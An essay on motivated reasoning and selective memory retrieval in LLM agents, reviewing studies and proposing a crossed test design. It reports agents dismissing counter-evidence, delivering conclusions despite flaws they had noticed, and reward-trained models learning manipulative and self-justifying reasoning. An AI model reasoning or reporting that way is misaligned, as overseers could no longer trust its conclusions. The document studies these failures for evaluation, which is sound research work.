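An agent might acquire a stake just by making a decision, even without a persona. People tend to remember an option they chose as better than it was and the rejected one as worse, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested language models for this bias with one experiment on memory and another on evaluation.

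In the memory experiment, 17 models chose one option from each of five pairs. Every option had ten features, some good ("very comfortable seats") and some bad ("unidentified rattling sound"). Later in the same conversation, each model had to match a list of features to the options, including new features that belonged to none of the options.

Most models tended to attribute good features to the options they had chosen, but the GPT models did the same with bad features. A model protecting its choice should have attributed the bad features to the rejected option, as people tend to. Attributing both kinds to the chosen option looks more like a habit of naming whichever option is more prominent in the conversation, which supports the deflationary reading.

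Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias in this experiment, and larger models generally showed less bias than smaller ones from the same family. The original descriptions were still in the context window, so a capable model could look up the answers. The errors therefore came from misreading available text, not from failing to retrieve a stored record.

In the evaluation experiment, which did not depend on memory, one agent chose between two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral characteristics assigned at random. A second agent learned of the decision and interpreted the neutral characteristics. GPT-4o then scored each interpretation from −5 for very unfavourable to 5 for very favourable. Most of the 19 models interpreted the chosen candidate's neutral characteristics favourably or neutrally, and all interpreted the rejected candidate's unfavourably. The 284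 people who did a similar task averaged 2.11 for the option they chose and −2.17 for the one they rejected, a wider gap than many of the models showed.

Some of this could be a reasonable inference, since learning that someone chose a candidate is weak evidence that the candidate is good. But when Zhuang and colleagues changed "was chosen" to "was chosen by you", the gap between the two scores grew from 3.9 to 5.8 points. The original scores for the chosen candidate varied widely, so the size of this increase is uncertain.

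The words "by you" may have given the agent something to defend. They may also have made the prompt resemble texts in which people defend their own decisions. Zhuang and colleagues suggest the bias came from human-written training data. Xiao and Yu, by contrast, found no sign that agents persist with a failed search because it is their own.

Two differences could explain why Zhuang and colleagues found a bias when Pate and colleagues did not find the human pattern. Pate and colleagues used political cues that referred to a party affiliation the models didn't have, whereas Zhuang and colleagues' choice experiments put an actual decision into the conversation. Zhuang and colleagues also compared how each model treated two options, while Pate and colleagues asked whether models and people responded alike across many conditions. A model could easily show the bias in the choice experiments and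 fail to match people on the energy law.

### Signs of rationalisation inside the model

All these experiments infer bias from a model's answers. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for it in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They gave three small open-weight models multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint. The hint was a formatting tag that marked one option as correct, an expert's suggestion, or an answer inserted into the conversation as if the model had already given it.

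The researchers sorted the responses by comparing the two answers:

- motivated, if the model switched to the hinted answer;
- aligned, if it gave the hinted answer with or without the hint;
- resistant, if it kept a different answer despite the hint.

The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that predict these labels from the activations. Some probes read the activations just before the model started writing its reasoning, and others at the end of the reasoning. They excluded responses that openly mentioned the expert or the tag, so the probes had to detect an influence the model had not acknowledged.

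Mirtaheri and Belkin measured how often a probe scored a randomly chosen motivated case above a randomly chosen case of another kind. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Before the model had written any reasoning, the figure was between 65 and 82 per cent, depending on the model, the questions and the type of hint.

When the task was only to distinguish motivated cases from aligned ones, the early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small language model that was given the question, the full reasoning and the answer. The probes that used the activations at the end did better than GPT-5-nano, by a large margin for the Qwen and Gemma models but a small one for Llama.

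In one test with Qwen, a separate probe identified the hinted option with 99 per cent accuracy at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell almost to chance in the middle and rose to 95 per cent near the end, although the reasoning never mentioned the hint. This suggests the model returned to the hint as it approached an answer. But probes could often recover the hint even when the model didn't follow it, so finding the hint in the activations doesn't show that it determined the answer.

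The label "motivated" is purely functional here. A model has no obvious stake in agreeing with an expert. An expert's opinion is also evidence, so switching can be sensible even if the explanation is misleading because it doesn't mention the expert. The researchers used every option as a hint, so some "motivated" switches would have been from a wrong answer to the right one. Models probably also switch more often when they are unsure, and the early probes may partly detect that uncertainty. Mirtaheri and Belkin acknowledge that they don't know which features the probes use or whether those features cause the switch.

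If something similar happens in agents, an agent's first query could already be slanted. An investigator might then find nothing wrong in the agent's written reasoning.

### A doubt the agent dismissed

Investigators often have only a transcript and the files an agent produced. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 800 such records for *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* by giving 100 research tasks to each of eight agents. They sorted the failures into 45 patterns. Their example of confirmation bias comes from an agent that ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

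The agent generated artificial data on slipping and tested how accurately several models could detect the slips. None exceeded 85 per cent, so the agent declared its hypothesis refuted. In its discussion, it called it "plausible" that the artificial data might be harder than real data, but dismissed the possibility with three arguments that Fei and colleagues consider irrelevant. Yet the agent had achieved 100 per cent in an earlier version of the experiment with larger slips, so it already had evidence that the result depended on how difficult it had made the data.

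Fei and colleagues describe this as a motivated dismissal that protected the headline "refuted". The agent did ignore relevant evidence, but they don't establish why it would have preferred a refutation. A score of 100 per cent may have made the first version look too easy, in which case making the task harder was a sensible step that went too far. The agent may have failed to connect the earlier run with its later doubt. It may also have raised and answered an objection because research papers usually do.

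The categories also overlap, and the slip experiment could plausibly belong in any of three. Fei and colleagues define confirmation bias as focusing on favourable data while ignoring failed checks and counter-evidence. A second category covers agents that acknowledge counter-evidence but leave it out of their conclusions (60.8 per cent of runs), and a third covers agents that force the experiment to fit a predetermined outcome (39.2 per cent).

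An AI judge assigned these labels after examining the complete records. On 50 runs that human experts had also labelled, its agreement with them was good, at 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. That figure covers all 45 patterns together, and Fei and colleagues do not report how well the judge recognised confirmation bias alone.

Another of their findings suggests a simpler explanation for the dismissed doubt. In 82.5 per cent of runs, the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and delivered the conclusion anyway. An agent that so often fails to act on its doubts may ignore them regardless of which conclusion they undermine. To call the dismissal motivated, an investigator would need to know whether the agent would have taken the same doubt more seriously if it had supported the headline, which a single transcript can't show.

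### Does it matter whether an agent steers by reward?

According to one informal argument, language agents should be less prone to motivated reasoning than people. On this view, people choose what to think about partly by how rewarding they expect a thought to be, much as they choose actions. Examining evidence against a cherished belief could mean admitting a mistake and rethinking a great deal, so their attention drifts elsewhere. A language model doesn't normally choose its next sentence by forecasting a reward, so it should show only the traces of motivated reasoning that it learned from human writing. A developer can also program an agent to look for counter-evidence before every important decision, while people have to remember and be willing to do so.

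The argument is plausible for a model that has only learned to predict text. But developers also train many models by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earned a reward more likely. The model doesn't have to forecast a reward while it reasons if training has already shaped what it tends to write. People who make the argument sometimes concede that such a model would be biased towards what its training rewarded.

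*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained models to earn good ratings from simulated users. The models' written reasoning consistently justified highly rewarded behaviour, even when this required misreading the situation. The paper calls this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", but could not establish the mechanism.

*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports a similar change in ordinary reinforcement learning, with no direct pressure on the written reasoning. When researchers gave models goals that conflicted with what training had rewarded, the models' reasoning shifted from genuine to motivated during training on five tasks, as judged by another model.

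Reward can also guide the retriever when it does not guide the language model. MemRL ranks memories by past reward, which resembles the process that the argument attributes to people.

Even so, MemRL's ranking would not count as motivated on the functional reading, because its utility scores stay the same when the manager switches from wanting approval to wanting a rejection. On the stake reading, it is also hard to say that the agent retrieves those notes because they serve a current goal.

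The result could be different if reinforcement learning also trained the model to write queries. A model rewarded for approvals might learn to search in ways that avoid failed trials when its goal is approval, and to look for them when its goal is rejection. Its retrieval would then depend on which conclusion it preferred. Rewarding accurate reports should instead teach it to look for failed trials under either goal. These are inferences, because the two studies of reward-trained models examined written reasoning, not the records an agent looks up.

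## How could a test detect selective remembering?

A test could give an agent the same memory store twice, change only the conclusion it is meant to favor, and compare the records it retrieves. No published study appears to have done this. The test could borrow from existing benchmarks, which check whether agents retrieve the right memory, and from a recent method that estimates how much the documents an agent read differ from the full set available to it.

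### What existing benchmarks measure

*MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao et al., 2026) tested six memory systems on simulated conversations with 12 invented users. Each user's history ran to about 52 sessions and contained memories that conflicted in one of three ways. A user might have moved house, so only the newer address was right. A later remark might wrongly contradict a fixed fact, such as a birthplace. Or two preferences might each hold under different conditions, such as coffee in the morning and milk in the evening.

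The benchmark scores retrieval as well as answers. It checks whether the memory that supports the right answer is among the first three results, and gives 1 point for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. These scores help to show whether a failure occurred in retrieval or in answering. When a user's circumstances had changed, LangMem retrieved the right memory for 78 per cent of questions but answered only 50 per cent correctly. Mem0 retrieved it for only 20 per cent. For most systems, most wrong answers came when the right memory was missing from the results.

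Tao and colleagues also kept the histories fixed and changed only the wording of the questions, so that the questions no longer named the fact being tested. All six systems then retrieved the right memory less often, with drops of 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points. A test of selective remembering needs the same kind of comparison, but with the histories and questions fixed and only the agent's goal changed.

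A benchmark like this could still miss selective remembering. Each MemConflict question has exactly one valid memory, but the migration agent's notes on clean and failed trials are all true. If the agent retrieved notes on three clean trials, each note would be a valid memory, and the slant would show only in the mix of clean and failed trials.

*SubtleMemory* (Wang, Sun et al., 2026) describes a way to separate failures of writing, retrieval and answering. It compares a system's own retrieval with two easier conditions. In one, the answering model receives the notes stored from the relevant conversations, and in the other it receives the conversations themselves. If the model succeeds only with the conversations, the system lost something when it wrote its notes. If the model fails with the system's own retrieval but succeeds with the right notes, the fault was in retrieval.

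When memories contradicted each other, GPT-5.4 gave an acceptable answer in 69 per cent of cases when given the original conversations and 50 per cent when using the best memory system. Models therefore have trouble with contradictory records even when they have no goal that favours either side. A test of selective remembering needs a neutral condition, without such a goal, to measure how much of the trouble occurs anyway.

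Two studies described earlier come close to the missing experiment. Xiao and Yu kept the documents fixed but varied a hypothesis rather than a desired conclusion. Pate and colleagues varied the goal, but their models had no memory store to search.

### Estimating what the whole store supports

*Search Shapes Conclusions* starts with a fixed list of all the documents available for a question, called the candidate pool. Each document has a score from −1 to 1 for which side it supports and how strongly. The average score indicates which conclusion the evidence supports, both for the whole pool and for just the documents the agent read.

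Suppose the migration agent's store holds 40 records, with 20 clean trials scored 1 and 20 failed trials scored −1. The average score of all the records is 0. If the agent reads seven clean trials and three failed ones, the average score of the records it reads is 0.4.

Scoring every document in a large pool can take a lot of work, so the method estimates the pool average from the documents the agent read. It gives less weight to documents the agent was likely to choose. Suppose the agent makes ten picks from 40 records and may pick the same record more than once. On each pick, every clean trial has a 3.5 per cent chance of being chosen and every failed trial a 1.5 per cent chance, compared with 2.5 per cent if all the records were equally likely.

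Dividing 2.5 by the actual chance gives each clean trial a weight of about 0.71 and each failed trial a weight of about 1.67. Seven clean trials then count for 5, and three failed trials also count for 5, so they cancel out and the corrected average is 0, which matches the pool's average.

The full method also uses a model to predict each document's score before the search begins. Its estimate is

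$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{m} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Y_t - m_t}{N\,p_t\,s_t}$$

where $N$ is the number of documents, $K$ is the maximum number of search rounds and $T$ is the number of rounds the agent completed. In round $t$, the agent reads a document with score $Y_t$ and predicted score $m_t$. The probability of choosing that document is $p_t$, and the probability that the search lasts until that round is $s_t$. The average prediction for the whole pool is $\bar{m}$.

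The estimate starts from the average prediction and corrects it using the prediction errors on the documents the agent read. A document twice as likely to be chosen contributes its error twice as often, but dividing by $p_t$ halves each contribution. In each round, the expected correction is therefore the average prediction error over the whole pool. Dividing by $s_t$ makes up for rounds lost when the agent stops early.

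Adding the average error to the average prediction gives the pool average, so the estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor. This proof requires accurate records of the probabilities. Every document must also have some chance of being chosen, and every round some chance of being reached.

Estimates based on a few documents vary widely, so the researchers move them partway back towards the prediction. They tested this version on Open Deep Research, a publicly available agent, using 36 debatable claims. They replaced its web search with a fixed collection of documents and ran each search once with supporting documents ranked higher and again with opposing documents ranked higher.

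After the agent had read two documents, the method's average error was 0.229, which was 60.1 per cent lower than the 0.573 for a plain average of those documents. The difference between the estimates under the two rankings fell by 87.2 per cent, from 0.585 to 0.075.

The predictions could account for most of this improvement. Using them alone, without anything the agent read, would have reduced the error by 58 per cent and removed the effect of ranking. In another test, with up to ten rounds of search, a simpler adjustment had a lower error than the full method (0.243 against 0.310), though it was more sensitive to ranking. The correction is sound in theory, but these results don't show a large practical advantage over simpler methods.

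### Why correcting the estimate hides the effect of the search

Suppose an agent seeking approval reads ten trials, seven of them clean, and an agent seeking rejection reads ten, four of them clean. Their uncorrected averages are 0.4 and −0.2. Both agents searched the same store, so if the correction works, their corrected estimates will both average 0, as will the difference between them, even though the agents read different evidence.

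A search policy is the way an agent searches, chooses documents and decides when to stop. *Search Shapes Conclusions* proves that an estimate can't detect selective remembering if it recovers the pool average under every search policy, because the correction removes the difference that the test needs to measure. To measure that difference, an investigator has to change the search policy and compare the uncorrected averages.

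The researchers did this in 4,800 searches on medical questions. Either the agent's search procedure selected the documents or they were chosen at random, and either the agent decided when to stop or the search lasted ten rounds. The effect of the agent's selection was fairly repeatable, at about 0.68 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between runs. The effect of its stopping decisions was much less repeatable, at about 0.10. As expected from the proof, differences between corrected estimates correlated only weakly with the selection effect, at 0.24 and 0.27 for the two models tested.

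An investigator reviewing one past decision could use the correction to estimate what the agent's notes as a whole supported. To find out whether the goal changed what the agent retrieved, the investigator would have to rerun the search with a different goal.

Memory stores suit this method because an investigator can list every record, which is impossible for the open web. But many retrievers always return the same few records for a given query, so the rest have no chance of being chosen and the correction cannot account for them. The method can then give only a range for the average. If the agent could only have retrieved the ten records it read, the average for all 40 could be anywhere from −0.65 to 0.85. With a store this small, reading all 40 records is easier than estimating their average.

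### A proposed test

The following design is a proposal, not a published experiment. An investigator writes 40 notes on trials of the new database system, 20 suggesting that it is reliable and 20 suggesting that it is not. Each clean trial has a counterpart that failed under similar conditions. For example, the network might drop for about 30 seconds in both trials, with no records missing afterwards in one and 12 missing in the other.

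The notes on the two sides should match in length, date and layout, since retrievers can rank a document higher because it is short or states its main fact early. The notes should also be equally similar to the topic. The investigator can check this by scoring them all against several neutral queries and rewriting any pair whose scores differ noticeably. The match will still be imperfect, so half the runs should use a second version of the store in which every outcome is reversed. Any feature that makes one note easier to find will then help each side equally often.

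The agent has to answer the question "Is the new system reliable?" In one run its goal is to get the migration approved, and in another it is to get the migration rejected. In a third, it only has to find the correct answer. The agent writes its own queries and opens exactly ten notes. The retrieval gap is

$$G = \frac{f_{\text{approve}} - f_{\text{reject}}}{10}$$

where $f$ is the number of opened notes that support the claim. If seven do under the approval goal and four under the rejection goal, the gap is 0.3. The third run helps to show where the gap comes from. If the agent opens five supporting notes when it only has to be accurate, the approval goal has added two and the rejection goal has removed one.

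One pair of runs would be weak evidence, because if both agents chose ten notes at random, a gap of 0.3 or more in this direction would still occur about one time in ten. With 50 different stores, chance alone would rarely move the average gap more than 0.06 from zero. The stores should cover different claims, because repeated tests on one store would mostly reproduce the effects of its particular notes.

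A separate version could let the agent decide when to stop. Since stopping effects were hard to reproduce in the medical searches, this version would probably need many more runs.

### Separating retrieval from weighing

An agent can also reach a one-sided answer from balanced evidence. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied AI judges that use tools to check another agent's work. They gave the judges a false note attributed to an authority. The note overturned up to 40 per cent of a judge's previously correct verdicts, even though the judges gathered decisive evidence. Some judges verified the work, reached the correct conclusion and then deferred to the note. Others invented support for the wrong verdict. Others stopped at the first sign that the note was right, and only these judges had failed to search properly.

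The test can separate retrieval from weighing by setting the goals for the search and the answer independently. An agent searches under one goal, and the investigator saves the ten notes it opens. A new session of the same model then receives those notes in random order and answers under either the same goal or the opposite one. The new session cannot search the store or see the first session's queries and reasoning, because these could reveal the earlier goal. The table shows invented results, given as the agent's confidence that the system is reliable.

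| Notes retrieved under | Answer under approval goal | Answer under rejection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Approval goal (7 for, 3 against) | 80% | 70% |
| Rejection goal (4 for, 6 against) | 50% | 40% |

Changing the notes changes the answering agent's confidence by 30 percentage points, whatever its goal, while changing its goal adds or removes 10 points, whichever notes it receives. An agent that wanted approval throughout would therefore be 40 points more confident than one that wanted rejection throughout. Selective retrieval accounts for three-quarters of that difference and biased weighing for the rest.

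This calculation works because the two effects add together. If the answering goal mattered only when the notes were one-sided, no single split between the two effects would describe the results, and the investigator should report all four figures.

*Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky, 2026) used a similar crossed design. Its systems had to work out facts about invented people from sources with known biases, such as a planner that overstated what the person would do. The study varied the quality of the information taken from the sources and the method of resolving conflicts between them. The best and worst combinations differed by 10.9 percentage points in accuracy, and the conflict-resolution method accounted for about 81 per cent of that difference. But one method was trained on labelled examples and the other was an untrained prompt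 to GPT-5.4, so that figure applies only to this comparison.

### Ruling out other explanations

An optimistically worded query may retrieve notes on clean trials only because they share words with it, so the notes should describe both outcomes in the same words as far as possible.

The store could also include decoys. *UTILMEM* (Qing, Shi and Vosoughi, 2026) added conversations that shared five to ten keywords with the real evidence but were about something else. Here, a decoy could describe an unrelated printer as "stable" and "approved". If the approval goal retrieves decoys as readily as clean trials, the search is probably just matching words. Decoys should not count towards the ten notes.

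The investigator can also test whether a gap comes from the agent's queries by giving the agent the same neutral query under both goals and letting it choose which results to open. If the gap disappears, the agent's queries caused it. If the gap remains, the agent is opening the results selectively. A gap caused by queries still counts as selective remembering if it persists across many wordings of the goal.

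The goal given to the agent in a test must not explicitly ask for one-sided evidence, because an agent that then retrieves only supporting evidence is following instructions. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) grades prompts on five levels, from neutral interest in a claim to a demand for an article supporting it. A goal such as "Get the migration approved" leaves more room for counter-evidence than such a demand, because the agent still has to say whether the system is reliable.

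Deference to the user is harder to rule out. The test can set the agent's goal against the user's opinion, for example by giving the agent the job of getting a system approved while the user says she suspects it is unreliable. If the agent then retrieves mostly failed trials, it is probably deferring to the user. The memory store should contain no opinions, since Xiang and colleagues found that remembered opinions can sway factual answers.

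However, an agent with an assigned goal may just be following instructions. A stricter version of the test would state no preference but make one answer more work for the agent, for example by requiring it to plan another round of trials if it answers "no". If the agent favoured clean trials in that version, obedience would be a less likely explanation.

Differences between stores could also produce a gap. Each run should start from an identical copy of the store, and the agent should not be able to add notes during the test. If the system ranks records by past reward, the investigator should reset the utility scores because they may reflect earlier goals.

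A separate experiment could test how goals affect note-taking by having agents with opposite goals take notes on the same 40 trials. An agent with no stake would then search both sets of notes. *Interpreting at Write Time* reports that notes written for a single goal did worse on average than notes written with no goal in view, even on questions about that goal. Some systems may keep several accounts of the same events. *Rashomon Memory* (2026) proposes a system in which agents with different goals each store their own version and argue over which to use. A fair test of such a system would have to copy every version.

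A goal can also make some records more relevant. For example, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* points out that records of unsuccessful attempts can help an agent recover from a failure. People who don't know the agent's goal should therefore rate how relevant each note is to the question about reliability. The main comparison would use only pairs of notes rated equally relevant.

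The investigator can add a pair of goals that favour neither answer, such as writing the report for engineers and writing it for accountants. The agent might retrieve different notes under each goal, but the share that supports the claim should not consistently differ. If it does, either the matching has failed or the choice of audience makes one outcome more relevant.

### Reversing the goal

After the agent answers, the investigator tells it in the same session that the company now wants the migration rejected, then asks the same question again. The change may bring back details that the first search missed, as it did for the students who switched from burglar to home buyer.

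Suppose an agent's first search returns three failed trials and misses the other 17. After its goal is reversed, the agent searches again and finds five of those 17. It might have found some of them in any second search, so other agents should search twice with the same goal. If they also miss 17 the first time and find two of those the second time, the reversal accounts for about three of the five.

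If a note is missing under both goals, selective remembering probably isn't the cause. *Keep It InMind* (2026) points out that a retriever usually has to choose records from the query alone, before the language model can apply its knowledge. The retriever may miss a note about a faulty network switch if the query doesn't mention that the billing office uses that switch. The investigator can check that such a note is still in the index by searching for its exact trial number.

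### Interpreting the results

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The gap persists across wordings, and answers change with the notes | Selective remembering |
| There is no gap, but answers change with the answering goal | Biased weighing |
| The gap appears only when the goal contains favourable words | Word overlap |
| Retrieval follows the user's opinion against the assigned goal | Deference to the user |
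| Goals that favour neither answer produce a similar gap | Poor matching or ordinary relevance |
| The same notes stay missing under both goals | A weakness of the retriever |
| Neither the notes nor the answers change with the goal | No detectable effect in this setting |

Several of these may be true of one agent. For instance, it might write one-sided queries and then discount the few failed trials it finds. The crossed design can measure both effects, but it cannot show whether the agent has a stake of its own, so it would establish motivated retrieval only on the functional reading.

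If the agent recovered the missing notes after the reversal, that would strengthen the case for selective remembering. Failing to recover them would not refute it, because the agent's first answer would still be in its context window and the agent might stick to it. In that case, the agent should find the missing notes more easily in a fresh session with the rejection goal than in the original session.

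### What the test would miss

The test covers only what the agent stored. If the agent saw a trial lose data but wrote only "trial complete", no later search of the store could reveal the loss. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that MemConflict does not model strategically omitted information either. To detect an omission, an investigator would have to compare the agent's notes with an independent record, such as the database's logs.

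Many real stores are also unbalanced. Suppose 39 notes describe trials that ran cleanly and one describes a trial that destroyed the company's billing records. Missing that note would change the share of supporting notes among the ten retrieved by only 0.1, but it could lead the agent to the wrong decision. The retrieval gap counts every note equally, so a test with rare but decisive evidence should record how often the agent finds the decisive note under each goal.

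Refusals could distort the comparison, as one model's empty responses would have done in Xiao and Yu's experiment. If an agent refused to seek a rejection whenever it had found mostly clean trials, the completed runs would make its retrieval look more one-sided than it was. The investigator should report the number of refusals under each goal and save the search log even when the agent gives no answer.

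Some commercial memory systems may not let outsiders see which records they retrieve. An investigator could still compare the agent's answers under opposite goals, but could not tell whether the agent gave a one-sided answer because it never retrieved the opposing records or because it read and dismissed them.
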